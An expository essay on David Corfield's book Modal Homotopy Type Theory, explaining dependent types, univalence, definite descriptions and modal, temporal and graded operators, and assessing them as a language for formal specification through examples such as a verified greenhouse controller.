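# David Corfield's Modal Homotopy Type Theory (2020) as a language for formal specification

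## The logic before the book: dependent types and why a type can state a specification

Philosophers who formalise their arguments mostly use predicate logic, set theory and modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility. In his book *Modal Homotopy Type Theory* (2020), the philosopher David Corfield argues that they should instead use dependent type theory, a formalism from mathematics and computer science, with modal operators added. When he announced the book on its publication day, 6 February 2020, Corfield listed the questions it takes up, in order: why types, why dependent types, why homotopy types, why modal types. The first two matter most for writing a specification, a formal statement of what a system must do, which someone can check the system against.

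Corfield is a philosopher of mathematics who taught at the University of Kent until 2024. In 2008 he helped found the nLab, a wiki for category theory and related subjects. His lecture slides *The Fivefold Way* (2025) list him as an independent researcher funded by ARIA, a British research agency. Charles University in Prague has given him a two-year research chair starting in September 2026, according to its lecture invitation *Pozvánka na přednášku* (2026).

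Corfield's precedent is Bertrand Russell, who wrote in a 1914 essay, "Logic as the Essence of Philosophy", that the old logic had put thought "in fetters" and that the new logic of Frege and Peano "gives it wings". The old logic dealt mainly with sentences that attach a predicate to a subject, such as "all men are mortal". The new logic could also express relations between several things, and its quantifiers, "for every" (∀) and "there is" (∃), could be nested inside one another. Russell had already used it in 1905 to analyse phrases like "the present King of France". *Modal Dependent Type Theory*, a research proposal Corfield wrote after the book, traces a century of formal philosophy back to that small step.

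Take the sentence "every team has a captain". In predicate logic it becomes:

∀x (Team(x) → ∃y (Player(y) ∧ PlaysFor(y, x) ∧ Captains(y, x)))

In words, for every x, if x is a team, then there is a y such that y is a player, y plays for x and y captains x. This works, but x and y range over everything there is. The number 7 satisfies the condition on x, because 7 is not a team and a conditional with a false first half counts as true. In his draft chapter *Dependent types*, Corfield makes the same complaint about "all ravens are black", whose variable ranges over tables, numbers and "perhaps even your filial duty". Logicians usually restrict the domain to something sensible, as he grants, but they tend to do it informally and outside the formula. Captains(7, 7) is still a well-formed expression, and predicate logic treats it as false, though most people would call it nonsense.

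Many-sorted predicate logic, an older system, solves part of this problem by assigning each variable a sort, so that x ranges over teams and y over players. But it has no sorts that depend on a variable, such as "players of team x".

### Types, contexts, sums and products

In type theory every element belongs to a type, and a type comes with rules for making and using its elements. Corfield (2017), in *Expressing ‘the structure of’ in homotopy type theory*, says that to introduce a type A one has to settle what it is to be an element of A and what it is for two elements of A to be equal. The notation a : A means that a is an element of A. In set theory, the similar-looking a ∈ A is a claim about two objects already given, and one can try to prove or refute it. In type theory, as Shulman (2017) explains in *Homotopy type theory*, an element's type is part of its nature, so the question of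 whether it belongs to some other type doesn't arise.

A dependent type is a type that varies with an element of another type:

t : Team ⊢ Player(t) : Type

The symbol ⊢ separates assumptions from what holds under them. Given a team t, there is a type of players of t, and each team has its own. The ordered list of assumptions on the left is the context. Later assumptions may depend on earlier ones, as in the context t : Team, p : Player(t), where swapping the two entries would leave p with a type that makes no sense yet. An exercise in linear algebra supplies a longer example for Corfield (2024), in *Homotopy type theory and its modal variants*:

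k : Field, V : FinVect(k), f : Endo(V, k)

Here k is a field, V is a finite-dimensional vector space over k, and f is a linear map from V to itself. Mathematicians already introduce assumptions in this order when they write "let k be a field and V a vector space over k".

Two constructions turn a dependent type into a type that no longer varies. Suppose that B(x) is a type for each x : A.

- The dependent sum Σ(x : A) B(x) is the type of pairs (a, b) with a : A and b : B(a).
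- The dependent product ∏(x : A) B(x) is the type of functions f such that f(a) : B(a) for every a : A.

With teams and players, the sum is the register of a whole league, each player filed under a team. An element of the product is a choice of one player from every team, and "the captain of" is such a choice. The sentence about captains can now be written as a type:

∏(t : Team) Σ(p : Player(t)) Captains(p, t)

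An element of this type is a function that takes a team and returns a pair consisting of a player of that team and a proof that this player captains it. The clauses Player(y) and PlaysFor(y, x) are no longer needed, because the type of p already carries that information. It is also no longer possible to write Captains(7, 7).

Captains(p, t) is itself a type here, the type of proofs that p captains t. Type theorists treat every proposition in this way, as a type whose elements are its proofs, and a proposition is true when its type has an element. The logical words then fall out as special cases of the two constructions:

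| A and B | Σ(x : A) B(x) | ∏(x : A) B(x) |
|---|---|---|
| two propositions, B not varying | A and B | A implies B |
| A a set, B(x) a proposition about x | some x in A satisfies B | every x in A satisfies B |
| two sets, B not varying | pairs from A and B | functions from A to B |

The top row is the easiest to check. A proof of "A and B" consists of a proof of A and a proof of B, so it is a pair. A proof of "A implies B" is a method that turns any proof of A into a proof of B, so it is a function.

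The sum is stronger than the "some" of ordinary logic. An element of the sum includes a particular x, the witness, whereas a mathematician can prove that something exists without knowing which thing it is. Homotopy type theory also has an operation called truncation, which discards the witness and keeps only the fact that one exists, and the truncated sum is, strictly speaking, the ordinary "some". For specifications, the version with the witness is usually preferable.

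### Why these two constructions

The sum and the product have a common origin, which can be stated with a little category theory. A category consists of objects and maps between them. A map from X to Y followed by a map from Y to Z gives a composite map from X to Z. Composition is associative, and each object has an identity map, which leaves any map it is composed with unchanged. Contexts form a category. In Shulman's account, a map from one context to another fills in the variables of the second with expressions built from the variables of the first, and composition is substitution. For example, if z and w are real variables, zw is a map from their context to the real numbers. Substituting x − 1 for z and x + 1 for w gives the composite (x − 1)(x + 1).

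An adjunction is a pair of translations between two categories, F in one direction and G in the other, such that maps from F(X) to Y correspond one to one with maps from X to G(Y), in a way that respects composition. F is then the left adjoint of G, and G the right adjoint of F.

Now consider the humble operation of adding an assumption. Take a type C that doesn't mention x and regard it as a type in a context that also contains x : A. Nothing happens to C; the x simply sits there unused. This operation has an adjoint on each side:

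- Maps from Σ(x : A) B(x) to C correspond to maps from B(x) to C in the context with x : A.
- Maps from C to ∏(x : A) B(x) correspond to maps from C to B(x) in the context with x : A.

Introductory logic courses teach a rule for each quantifier. To derive a proposition C from "some team plays in the UK", we derive it from "t plays in the UK", where t is a team about which we assume nothing else. To derive "every team plays in the UK" from C, we derive "t plays in the UK" from C for an arbitrary team t. William Lawvere, who began developing categorical logic in the 1960s, recognised that these rules make the quantifiers adjoints. This matters to Corfield because the modal operators he adds later also arise from adjunctions.

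### A specification as a type

Computer scientists can read all of this notation as a programming language. An element of A → B is given by an expression b : B that may use a variable x : A. Applying the function to some a : A gives b with a in place of x. The same rules govern proving an implication and writing a program. Corfield's proposal states the general principle that a program that meets a specification, an element of a type (which may be a proof of a proposition) and a map to an object in a category are one thing under three descriptions. This doctrine is called "computational trinitarianism", a name he admits is somewhat fanciful.

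Programmers already use types as weak specifications. A type checker rejects a program that supplies a number where a name is required, and Corfield's draft chapter cites the slogan "well-typed programs cannot go wrong". The strength of this guarantee depends on the types. A program of type State → Action will return an action in every state, but its type doesn't rule out terrible actions.

An illustration, which is not Corfield's, shows what dependent types add. A greenhouse must stay between 10 and 30 degrees. A state is a whole number in that range. Every hour a controller switches the heater on, which raises the temperature by one degree, or off, which lowers it by one. Let Safe(x, u) be the proposition that action u, taken in state x, leaves the temperature between 10 and 30. The specification "for every state x there is an action u, with a proof that u is safe in x" is the type

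∏(x : State) Σ(u : Action) Safe(x, u)

Here is one element of it. The function returns "on" when x is below 20 and "off" otherwise, and with each action it returns a proof. Below 20, the next temperature is x + 1, which lies between 11 and 20. From 20 upwards it is x − 1, which lies between 19 and 29. A function that returns pairs amounts to a pair of functions, so the type is equivalent to

Σ(f : State → Action) ∏(x : State) Safe(x, f(x))

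whose elements consist of a controller f and a proof that f picks a safe action in every state. Proving the specification and building the controller turn out to be the same job. This is where the witness earns its keep: a truncated "some" would establish that each state has a safe action without necessarily supplying a rule for choosing one.

A checker mechanically verifies that the function in the finished element covers every state x, and that each proof is a proof of Safe(x, u) for the action u that the function returns at x. If the two branches were swapped, the heater would come on at 30 degrees, and the element would have to include a proof that 31 is at most 30. No such proof exists, so the checker would reject the program. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the controller or how they found it.

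The check does not cover the actual greenhouse, though. On a frosty night the temperature could fall even with the heater on, and the plants could freeze although the proof is valid. Choosing definitions of State, Action and Safe that fit the world is separate work, and the ARIA programme's world models are an attempt at it.

The checker also has to recognise when two expressions are equal. For example, since f(12) computes to "on", a proof about f(12) should count as a proof about "on". Steve Awodey's draft chapter *Homotopy Type Theory* (2025) explains that in extensional type theory, one natural version of type theory, no algorithm can decide in general whether two terms are equal, which is a serious defect for use in proof assistants such as Agda and Lean. The usual remedy is to separate two notions of equality, one that the machine checks by computing and one that somebody has to prove.

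### Identity types and univalence

Equality that has to be proved is itself a type. For a, b : A there is an identity type Id(a, b), whose elements are identifications of a with b. Given two such identifications p and q, one can form Id(p, q), and so on. Type theorists call a type a set if any two of its elements have at most one identification, and a proposition in the strict sense if any two of its elements are equal. Homotopy type theory also allows types in which two elements have several distinct identifications. The name comes from topology, since the elements can be pictured as points of a space and the identifications as paths between them, and there may be more than one path from a to b.

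Types themselves are elements of a larger type, a universe U, so they have identity types too. Take A = {red, amber, green} and B = {stop, wait, go}. A set theorist counts these as two different sets, because they have different members. There are six ways to match them up one to one. The univalence axiom reads

(A = B) ≃ Equiv(A, B)

where the left side is the identity type of A and B in U, and the right side is the type of equivalences, which for sets are the one-to-one matchings. So A and B are identical in exactly six ways, and whatever someone establishes about A carries over to B along any of them. Which one they pick still matters. The rule "brake at red" becomes "brake at stop" under the obvious matching, and "brake at go" under a matching that pairs red with go. Added as a bare axiom, univalence also has a cost, since it comes with no instructions for computing. Corfield's slides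 mention cubical and higher observational type theory as ways around that.

The logic of Lean, the proof assistant behind much recent formal mathematics, includes the principle that any two proofs of the same identity are equal. As Corfield notes, this rules out types above the level of sets, and therefore univalence. The greenhouse specification can still be stated in Lean because temperatures and heater settings form sets and Safe(x, u) is a proposition, so dependent types are enough. The homotopical part of the theory starts to matter when a specification has to be transferred between different encodings of the same system, or when the system has symmetries that the formal language should respect.

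## The book's argument, 2020: context, identity and necessity in one formal language

Corfield takes his four questions in order, from types to modal types, and each answer adds a layer to the language. Chapter 1 deals with objections to formalising philosophy at all. Chapter 2 covers types and dependent types, chapter 3 homotopy types and chapter 4 modal types. Chapter 5 turns to geometry, and Corfield takes stock in a four-page last chapter. Much of this had appeared earlier. Chapter 3 reworks the 2017 paper on "the structure of", and Corfield describes chapter 4 as "little altered" from a preprint he posted in November 2018. The case for the whole language depends on what each layer does better than predicate logic, so it makes sense to test the layers separately.

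### Dependence

Ordinary-language philosophers of the mid-twentieth century complained that formal logic loses distinctions made in English. One of them, Gilbert Ryle, collected category mistakes, sentences that treat a thing as belonging to the wrong kind. "She came home in a flood of tears and a sedan-chair" is funny because the grammar pairs two things that don't belong together in meaning. In *Dependent types*, the draft of chapter 2, Corfield uses such oddities as evidence about types. Someone looking at a distant shore may wonder whether they see a seal or a smooth rock, and a rowdy group may be a street party or a fight, but nobody says "that is either a chair or a battle". He concludes that objects and events belong to different basic types, with no master type of "individuals" above them. Richard Montague's type theory, which linguists have long used, does have such a master type,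 so one can ask in it whether Vlad the Impaler is identical to the Battle of Hastings, a question that can't be written in Corfield's version.

Contexts do something subtler. Corfield (2022), in *Graded modalities and dependent type theory*, gives the example "Whenever someone's child dishonours them, they punish them for it", and writes its ingredients like this:

x : Person, y : Child(x), z : Dishonour(x, y) ⊢ Punish(x, y, z) : Type

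From left to right, the assumptions are a person x, a child y of x, and an act z by which y dishonoured x. The type of punishments of y by x for z can be formed only after these three assumptions. The "it" at the end of the English sentence refers to z. The whole sentence is the dependent product of this type over the three assumptions, so a proof of the sentence is a function that returns a punishment for every parent, child and act of dishonour.

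If x is King Lear and y is his daughter Cordelia, "Did Lear punish Cordelia for it?" still needs a z. If her refusal to flatter him counts as dishonouring him, it supplies one, and the question has an answer. Otherwise there is no z, and the expression is unfinished and so neither true nor false. Corfield here cites R. G. Collingwood, who said in 1940 that a question "does not arise" when it involves a presupposition that nobody has in fact made. The notorious example is the title of another post, *Have You Left Off Beating Your Wife?* (2013), where Corfield adds that he doesn't take dependent type theory to be the last word on such puzzles.

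Predicate logic can express the sentence about punishment too: for all x, y and z, if x is a person, y a child of x and z an act by which y dishonours x, then x punishes y for z. The two versions are true in the same circumstances, but they are derived from the English differently. Göran Sundholm showed this in 1986 with "if a farmer owns a donkey, then he beats it". A word-for-word translation into predicate logic leaves the variable for "it" outside the scope of its quantifier. Logicians get round this by first rewriting the sentence as "all farmers beat any donkey that they own", which has no "it". Sundholm's analysis, which Corfield adopts, keeps the sentence's original structure. It treats a donkey-owning farmer as a farmer together with a donkey and a proof of ownership, and "it" refers to that donkey.

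The dependent sum also helps with a complaint by Bede Rundle, who argued in 1983 that the logician's "and" misses most of what the word does. "He used to lie in the sun and play cards" doesn't mean the same as "he used to lie in the sun and he used to play cards", because in the first he plays cards while lying in the sun. In a dependent sum the second part may refer back to the first, so the type can specify that he played cards at the time he was lying in the sun.

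For specifications, the main benefit is probably that contexts make authors state conditions they might otherwise leave implicit. Suppose a rule says that an operator must reset the alarm that went off. In predicate logic, whether the operator breaks this rule on a day with no alarms depends on where its author put the clause about the alarm. In a typed version, "reset" takes an alarm event as an input, so the author has to say where the event comes from. A rule that covers every alarm event then clearly requires nothing when there are none.

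But someone has to choose the types, and English doesn't always make the choice clear. In the draft chapter's example, two volumes that each contain the three books of *The Lord of the Rings* count as two, three or six books, depending on whether a book is a physical object, a text or an instance of a text. It is also unclear whether "black" should apply only to birds or to everything that persists in space and time. A type checker catches only the category mistakes that the chosen types rule out.

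### Identity

Homotopy types enter the argument through the word "the". With K for "is presently King of France" and B for "is bald", Russell's analysis of "the present King of France is bald" is

∃x (K(x) ∧ ∀y (K(y) → y = x) ∧ B(x))

Bertrand Russell analysed "The present King of France is bald" as the claim that there is a king, there is no other, and he is bald. Since France has no king, the sentence is false. Its denial has two readings, which *The King of France* (2013) sets out in symbols. The denial is true if "not" covers the whole formula, but false if "not" covers only B(x), "x is bald", because it then still asserts that there is a king. P. F. Strawson objected in 1950 that the sentence presupposes a king without asserting that there is one, so when France has no king, the question of whether he is bald doesn't arise.

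Corfield's rule is close to Strawson's view. It uses the type

isContr(A) := Σ(a : A) ∏(x : A) Id(a, x)

An element of isContr(A) consists of an element a of A together with a coherent way of identifying a with every x in A. When there is such an element, type theorists call A contractible, after spaces that shrink to a point. One may introduce the term "the A" only when given an element of isContr(A), and "the A" is then a. In 1780, "the present King of France" would have been Louis XVI. Today the type of present Kings of France is empty, so one can't form the term or any proposition that uses it.

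How much this settles is less clear. Corfield also allows "the A" under the assumption that A is contractible. So let K now be the type of present kings of France and consider

Σ(c : isContr(K)) Bald(the(K, c))

This type is well formed and expresses Russell's analysis, that there is exactly one king and he is bald. It has no elements, so it is false. Type theory can therefore express both Russell's and Strawson's analyses, and the formalism doesn't determine which is right about English. The writer has to choose between them, and readers can see that choice in the context.

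Many-sorted logic with a uniqueness quantifier could express everything so far. The homotopical part starts to matter when several objects seem to fit a description that begins with "the". Mathematicians speak of "the product" of two sets A and B, although A × B and B × A both qualify. Exactly one identification between the two respects the way each is built from A and B, and it swaps the entries of each pair. The type of products is therefore contractible, which justifies "the". Mathematicians hesitate to say "the algebraic closure" of a field (an enlargement in which every polynomial equation has a solution) because any two closures are isomorphic, but generally in more than one way.

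The traffic lights from the previous section are a simpler example. {red, amber, green} and {stop, wait, go} can be identified with each other in six ways, so "the three-element set" breaks the rule even though there is only one such set up to equivalence. If each set comes with an order, only one matching preserves it, so "the ordered three-element set" follows the rule. Corfield makes this point with the cyclic group of order 6, where "the" is justified only once someone has specified a generator.

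Another of Corfield's examples is closer to a practical problem. Two people talking to each other look at three identical balls in a row, and neither can tell the other which end is which. Corfield puts this symmetry into the context as a type with a single element that has two identifications with itself, one that leaves the row alone and one that reverses it. In that context "the ball in the middle" is legitimate but "the ball on the left" isn't, because an element of the dependent product has to stay in place when the row is reversed, and only the middle ball does. A specification for two interchangeable machines would need the same restriction, since an instruction to use "the left one" might mean something different to each machine.

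The rule also settles what "the structure of A" refers to, a question that has occupied philosophers of mathematics. Corfield takes the type of all X equipped with an equivalence to A. By univalence, this type is contractible, with A itself as an obvious representative. The structure of A is therefore just A, so there is little need for the phrase.

### Possibility and necessity

Modal logicians usually apply "possibly" and "necessarily" to propositions, but in English "possible" and "necessary" also modify nouns. Corfield's 2013 blog post *Modal Types* gives the examples of a director who calls an actor "a possible Hamlet" and a beef stew that has necessary ingredients, such as beef, and merely possible ones, such as ale. If propositions are only some of the types, modal operators might reasonably apply to all types.

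Corfield (2018), in *The ubiquity of modal types*, a talk given two months before he posted the preprint of chapter 4, shows how. Let W be a type of worlds, and let P(w) be a type for each w : W. Then

◇P(w) := Σ(v : W) P(v)

□P(w) := ∏(v : W) P(v)

The variable w does not appear on either right-hand side, because summing or multiplying over W gives a type that does not depend on it. Adding w : W as an unused assumption turns that type into a constant family over W, so ◇P and □P can be compared with P, which is also a family over W. Any x in P(w) gives an element (w, x) of ◇P(w), so whatever is actual is possible. Any f in □P(w) gives an element f(w) of P(w), so whatever is necessary is actual.

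For example, take three worlds, and let P(w) be the type of routes open in w from an ambulance station to a hospital.

| | Roadworks | Market day | Ordinary day | Elements of ◇P | Elements of □P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roadworks leave two routes open | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 | 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 |
| Roadworks close every route | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 + 2 + 3 = 5 | 0 × 2 × 3 = 0 |

An element of ◇P is a world paired with a route open in it, so a route counts once for each world in which it is open. An element of □P is a contingency plan with one open route for each world. The first row has twelve such plans. In the second row, ◇P has five elements, but no plan covers all three worlds.

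In ordinary modal logic, we can express only that an open route is possible in both rows and necessary in the first. Truncating the two types gives the same results. Without truncation, an element of the possibility type also gives a particular world and a route open in it, and an element of the necessity type gives an open route for each world. The greenhouse specification is a necessity type of this kind. Its worlds are the states, the proposition is that there is necessarily a safe action, and the controller with its proofs is an element of the type.

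A plan may use a different road in each world, so it is a stronger claim that one particular road stays open in all of them. Corfield's talk gives a parallel example. If W is the type of animals, grouped by species, then a "necessary leg" for Fido is a choice of one leg from every dog. "Front right leg" and "the last leg to have left the ground" are both such choices, but only the first comes from the body plan of the species. The first choice behaves like what Saul Kripke called a rigid designator, a name that picks out the same thing in every world.

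The types also resolve an old puzzle. The number 8 is necessarily greater than 7, and the number of planets is 8, yet it doesn't follow that the number of planets is necessarily greater than 7. Here 8 is a natural number, while "the number of planets" is a function from worlds to natural numbers. It returns 8 at our world and might return 6 at another, so we can't substitute it for the constant 8.

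Under these definitions, "possibly possibly P" is equivalent to "possibly P" for propositions, but keeping the witnesses can break this equivalence for types. An element of ◇◇P consists of a world and an element of ◇P, so the first row of the table has 3 × 7 = 21 of them instead of 7. Rijke, Shulman and Spitters (2019), in *Modalities in homotopy type theory*, note that applying an operator like ◇ twice is automatically equivalent to applying it once on propositions, but not on types in general. They restrict their theory to operators for which the equivalence holds on all types, which excludes Corfield's ◇ with all its witnesses.

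Mike Shulman raised a different point in a forum thread that Corfield (2016) started. With operators built like this, one talks about worlds explicitly, saying "1 + 1 = 2 in all worlds" instead of "necessarily 1 + 1 = 2". Ordinary dependent type theory can already do this, which someone could hold against the book. For specifications it looks like an advantage, because existing proof assistants can check such statements without new rules.

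It also lets W be any range of relevant situations. In chapter 4, Corfield treats worlds as extended contexts, an idea he takes from Aarne Ranta. For example, the opening of a story is a context, and the worlds are the ways of completing it. Corfield suggests evaluating "had I taken an aspirin this morning" by stripping the context back to this morning and continuing from there with the aspirin.

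### Possible players of possible teams

Combining modal operators with quantifiers raises an old dispute. The Barcan formula, named after the logician Ruth Barcan, is

◇∃x Q(x) → ∃x ◇Q(x)

According to the Barcan formula, if it is possible that something is Q, then there is something that is possibly Q. The converse formula is that if there is something that is possibly Q, then it is possible that something is Q. Corfield explains both in a 2013 post, using teams and their players as an example.

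Suppose, to fill in his example, that the actual teams are the Reds and the Blues, and that a third team, the Greens, might have existed but doesn't. Ann has never played, but she could have played for the Reds. She is therefore a possible player of an actual team, and so also of a possible team. Corfield calls the converse Barcan formula a "shadow" of this inclusion, what remains when we forget the witnesses. Bob could have played for the Greens and for nobody else. So possibly there is a team that Bob plays for, but there is no actual team that he possibly plays for, and the Barcan formula fails. It would hold if every possible team were actual.

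I find the diagnosis convincing as far as it goes, but the inclusion depends on our being able to identify the Reds in worlds other than the actual one. Otherwise "players the Reds might have had" means nothing. Metaphysicians have argued for decades about when a thing in one world counts as the counterpart of a thing in another. Type theory doesn't settle that question, but it does show where the assumption enters.

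### Accessibility and time

In the definitions above, every world is possible from every other. Modal logicians usually restrict this with an accessibility relation, which specifies which worlds are possible from a given world. Corfield's simplest version groups worlds by a map f : W → V and takes the sum or product only over worlds in the same group as w. In his 2022 slides, the map sends each dog to its owner, so a dog is "possibly a pug" if its owner has at least one pug, and "necessarily a pug" if its owner has only pugs.

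Grouping by a map always makes accessibility an equivalence relation. Every dog has the same owner as itself. If Rex has the same owner as Fido, then Fido has the same owner as Rex, and if Fido also has the same owner as Bella, so does Rex. The resulting logic is the strong system S5, in which whatever is possible is necessarily possible. S5 is wrong for anything irreversible, such as an intact vase becoming a broken one. Type theorists have also studied weaker operators. *Modal dependent type theory and dependent right adjoints*, for instance, concerns a necessity operator that satisfies a version of the K axiom, which says roughly that if "A implies B" and A are both necessary, so is B.

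For time, Corfield uses two types, one of instants and one of intervals, and two maps b and e that send each interval to its beginning and its end. Let A(t) be a proposition about the instant t. To say at t that A will hold at some time, take the sum over intervals i that begin at t:

FA(t) := Σ(i : Interval, b(i) = t) A(e(i))

With a product instead of the sum, the formula means that A will always hold. Exchanging b and e gives "A has held at some time" and "A has always held". Suppose an alarm sounds only at noon. An interval runs from eleven to noon, so at eleven it is true that the alarm will sound. No interval runs from one o'clock back to noon, so at one this is false, though it is then true that the alarm has sounded. The formulas distinguish future from past only because no interval runs backwards. (If intervals may have zero length, "will" includes the present.) Corfield adds that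 one can express "since" and "until" by quantifying over the ways to cut an interval in two. "Until" is needed for requirements such as "keep the valve shut until the pressure drops".

### Geometry

In chapter 5, *Spatial Types*, Corfield applies the machinery to space. Following Lawvere, he takes the points of a space to cohere, or hang together, and describes this cohesion through maps between spaces and a simpler base collection, such as sets. A space can be sent to its set of points or to its set of connected pieces. Two separate line segments, for example, have infinitely many points but only two pieces. A set can in turn be made into a space in which no points hang together, or into one in which they all do. These maps form a chain of adjunctions, and going from spaces to sets and back yields modalities, much as summing over W and returning to W yielded ◇. Corfield counts this in the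 language's favour because current geometry and topology need both spatial modalities and the finer notion of identity, and modal homotopy type theory offers both. He also hopes to revive a branch of philosophy that, according to *Reviving the Philosophy of Geometry*, faded in the twentieth century "for no good reason". The chapter is good evidence of the language's range, but weaker evidence on whether philosophers or engineers need all of it at once. Some of the spatial modalities are also more demanding than □ over an explicit type of worlds. The one that reduces a space to its separate points is of a kind that, as Rijke and colleagues note, generally requires changes to the basic rules of type theory.

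## Reception and plans for a sequel, 2020 to 2026

The book has had few reviews. Ansten Klev and Colin Zwanziger wrote the longest, a six-page review in *History and Philosophy of Logic* (2022). They introduce the book's theory as an extension of Per Martin-Löf's dependent type theory and call the book's title "perhaps intimidating". Their references include Ranta's 1994 book on the grammar of natural language and W. V. Quine's 1953 essay against combining necessity with quantifiers.

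Klev is a type theorist who wrote a doctorate under Göran Sundholm, whose reading of the donkey sentence Corfield adopts. In the abstract of a 2021 article, listed on PhilPeople, Klev argues that predicate logic is too blunt to show how much there is to identity. A 2023 paper by Klev applies modality first to the force of a speech act, roughly as "perhaps" softens an assertion, and arrives at an operator on propositions after two further steps, whereas Corfield starts with operators on types. The difference could matter for the word "must" in a specification, which may express an order or describe what happens in every possible state.

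The mathematician Hirokazu Nishimura wrote a one-page notice for zbMATH, a database of mathematical publications. Nishimura states the book's aim, recommends a textbook on homotopy type theory and summarises the chapters, but does not assess the arguments. Corfield mainly wanted to convert philosophers who are content with predicate logic, and none of them seems to have reviewed the book. It was out of print by 26 March 2020, seven weeks after publication, and Corfield wondered whether this was because it was selling well or because the publisher had expected little of it.

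### Why leave first-order logic?

Corfield had expected resistance to the book. In a comment on his announcement of it, the mathematician Tom Leinster asked how much of it was philosophy and how much was mathematics. Corfield replied that the harder job was to win over philosophers who knew little category theory or type theory. He had learned from two long online discussions six years earlier how reluctant people were to move beyond "minor variations on the first-order logic and set theory framework".

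Philosophers have decent reasons to stay with first-order logic. Most learn it as students, and Kurt Gödel proved in 1929 that its rules are enough to derive whatever follows logically from given premises. Dependent type theory, by contrast, is a family of systems, and specialists still argue about how best to define them.

Part of the reply is that nobody has to give up the old logic. In his 2022 slides, Corfield obtains it from dependent type theory by letting only propositions depend on elements, then allowing just one basic type, and then no longer mentioning that type. Classical logic also requires adding the law of excluded middle. But if a philosopher's problem fits inside the restricted logic, the full type theory may add little.

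Corfield (2020), in *Dependent Type Theory*, a talk to colleagues that November, tried to show that everyday problems don't fit. One of his examples comes from the philosopher Jason Stanley: "Every time John lit a cigarette, it rained." If John always smokes in New York while it rains in London, the sentence isn't true, so "rain" must have unspoken parameters for time and place. Each lighting z has a time t(z) and a location l(z), and the sentence becomes

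∏(z : John lights a cigarette) Rain(t(z), l(z))

This seems right, but first-order logic can do the same with a predicate for lightings and two functions that give their times and places. His example about knowledge is harder to copy:

X : Person, P : Proposition, p : P ⊢ Knows(X, P, p) : Proposition

Here, one can form the proposition "X knows P" only after giving a proof p of P. "Ann knows that the earth is flat" is therefore incomplete without such a proof, whereas epistemic logicians ordinarily count it as false. First-order formulas cannot take p as an argument. Whether English sentences need a place for p is much the same dispute as whether "The King of France is bald" is false or neither true nor false when France has no king.

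Corfield finished the talk by asking never to see "any untyped first-order logic again in this department".

The number theorist Kevin Buzzard chose the proof assistant Lean for his students partly because, he said, mathematicians already use dependent types without knowing it. Corfield (2020), in *In Further Praise of Dependent Types*, also draws on mathematics, and says mathematicians do this because they are speakers of natural language first. "Any number which has a proper divisor is greater than it" has the same structure as the sentence about the farmer and the donkey. That's a good reason to study dependent types, but a weaker reason to think philosophers need them, since mathematicians worked for most of the twentieth century with set theory as their official foundation.

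Corfield puts off discussing univalence in his post and sets aside both "modal" and "homotopy" in his talk, so his most accessible defences of the book defend only its second chapter.

### A use in the philosophy of physics

The homotopical part has found some use elsewhere. *Univalence and Ontic Structuralism* (Chen 2024) defends the view that objects have no identity beyond the structure they occupy. Critics had complained that nobody had stated this view in a rigorous logical framework. Chen proposes homotopy type theory with univalence, which makes isomorphic structures identical, as that framework.

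The test case is the "hole argument" in general relativity. Moving the metric field of a spacetime model, which fixes distances and durations, smoothly across the underlying points produces a second model isomorphic to the first. If the two represent different physical possibilities, the theory can't determine which one is actual. Univalence identifies the models, but other philosophers have objected that the argument is about physical possibilities, which facts about mathematical models don't settle. Chen answers by extending structuralism from mathematics to physical things, a substantial philosophical step that doesn't follow from the univalence axiom.

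In a footnote, Chen cites Corfield's book and an article by Dimitris Tsementzis and Hans Halvorson when suggesting that homotopy type theory might "perhaps even" affect philosophy as predicate logic and set theory once did. Chen is sympathetic to Corfield's large claim but hedges it. Chen's own case rests on univalence and does not use the modal operators. In the same footnote, Chen adds that people have not agreed on how homotopy type theory should serve as a foundation for science.

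### How modalities combine

The requirement "It must always be possible to stop the machine within five seconds" combines an obligation, a claim about all times, a possibility and a quantity. A language for such sentences needs rules for combining modalities, and mathematicians asked about such rules as soon as the book came out. Under the book's announcement, Tim Campion asked whether anyone had a "calculus of interrelated modalities".

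Campion meant truncation, which comes in levels. The level above the one that discards witnesses keeps the distinct elements but not the different ways two of them may be identified, and higher levels keep progressively more. Mathematicians solve problems one level at a time, so they need to know how the levels are related.

Corfield suggested graded modalities. Shulman called the question a topic of current research and described a construction that takes a suitable class of types and forms a new class, the types whose identity types all belong to the original class. Repeating this from the contractible types gives the propositions, then the sets, then the types one level above sets.

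By 2022 Corfield had simple examples to explain graded modalities to philosophers. In one, he groups people by home town, province and country, and reads "possibly P" at each level as "someone from the same place is P". If someone from Ann's town has a compatriot who plays the harp, then Ann has a compatriot who plays the harp, so "possibly" at town level followed by "possibly" at country level reduces to the second alone. Grades can also add up, as they do with time. If something happened at least two days before a moment that was at least three days ago, it happened at least five days ago.

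### Six systems for a second book

After the book, Corfield wrote a research proposal, *Modal Dependent Type Theory*, in which he calls the book's modal work a "solitary and very early philosophical foray". He asked for three years to study six systems, six months for each, and planned a monograph with a chapter on each system, on which Oxford University Press had first option. The proposal's title drops the word "homotopy", and only the last of the six systems clearly depends on homotopy.

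For the sequel, Corfield planned mostly to consolidate the material on dependent type theory. He wanted to connect contexts with David Lewis's idea of "scorekeeping", the running record of what the parties to a conversation take for granted. He also planned to cover words such as "large", which apply only to some types and mean something different for each, so that a large mouse is smaller than a small elephant.

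**General modal type theory** would fill the biggest gap. Corfield (2018) admitted in *Modal Types Revisited*, when he posted the draft of chapter 4, that the chapter ended "all too briefly" with the general framework of Shulman and his collaborators. That framework has several "modes", each with its own type theory, and adjunctions carry results from one to another. Corfield compares this with Robert Brandom's view that understanding a remark involves working out what follows from it given the speaker's commitments as well as one's own.

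Corfield also wanted to extend the "intermodalities" that Brendan Fong, David Jaz Myers and David Spivak use for systems with parts. In a system made of a pump and a tank, for example, a pump state *allows* a tank state if some joint behaviour of the two contains both states. It *ensures* the tank state if every joint behaviour that contains the pump state also contains the tank state. This is already close to engineering, since it lets someone state what one component has to do for another to stay safe.

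**Graded modal type theory** would add quantities. Computer scientists use grades to record, for instance, how many times a program may use a resource. In the early 1970s Lou Goble and Kit Fine wanted a modal logic that could express in how many possible worlds a proposition holds. In the ambulance example, if every route is closed in the roadworks world, "some route is open" still holds in the other two worlds. Ordinary "possibly" can't distinguish this from holding in only one. Corfield's Kent colleague Dominic Orchard told him that Goble's and Fine's systems are both instances of Orchard's own graded type theory. Corfield planned to examine phrases such as "quite possible" and "more likely than" in the same way.

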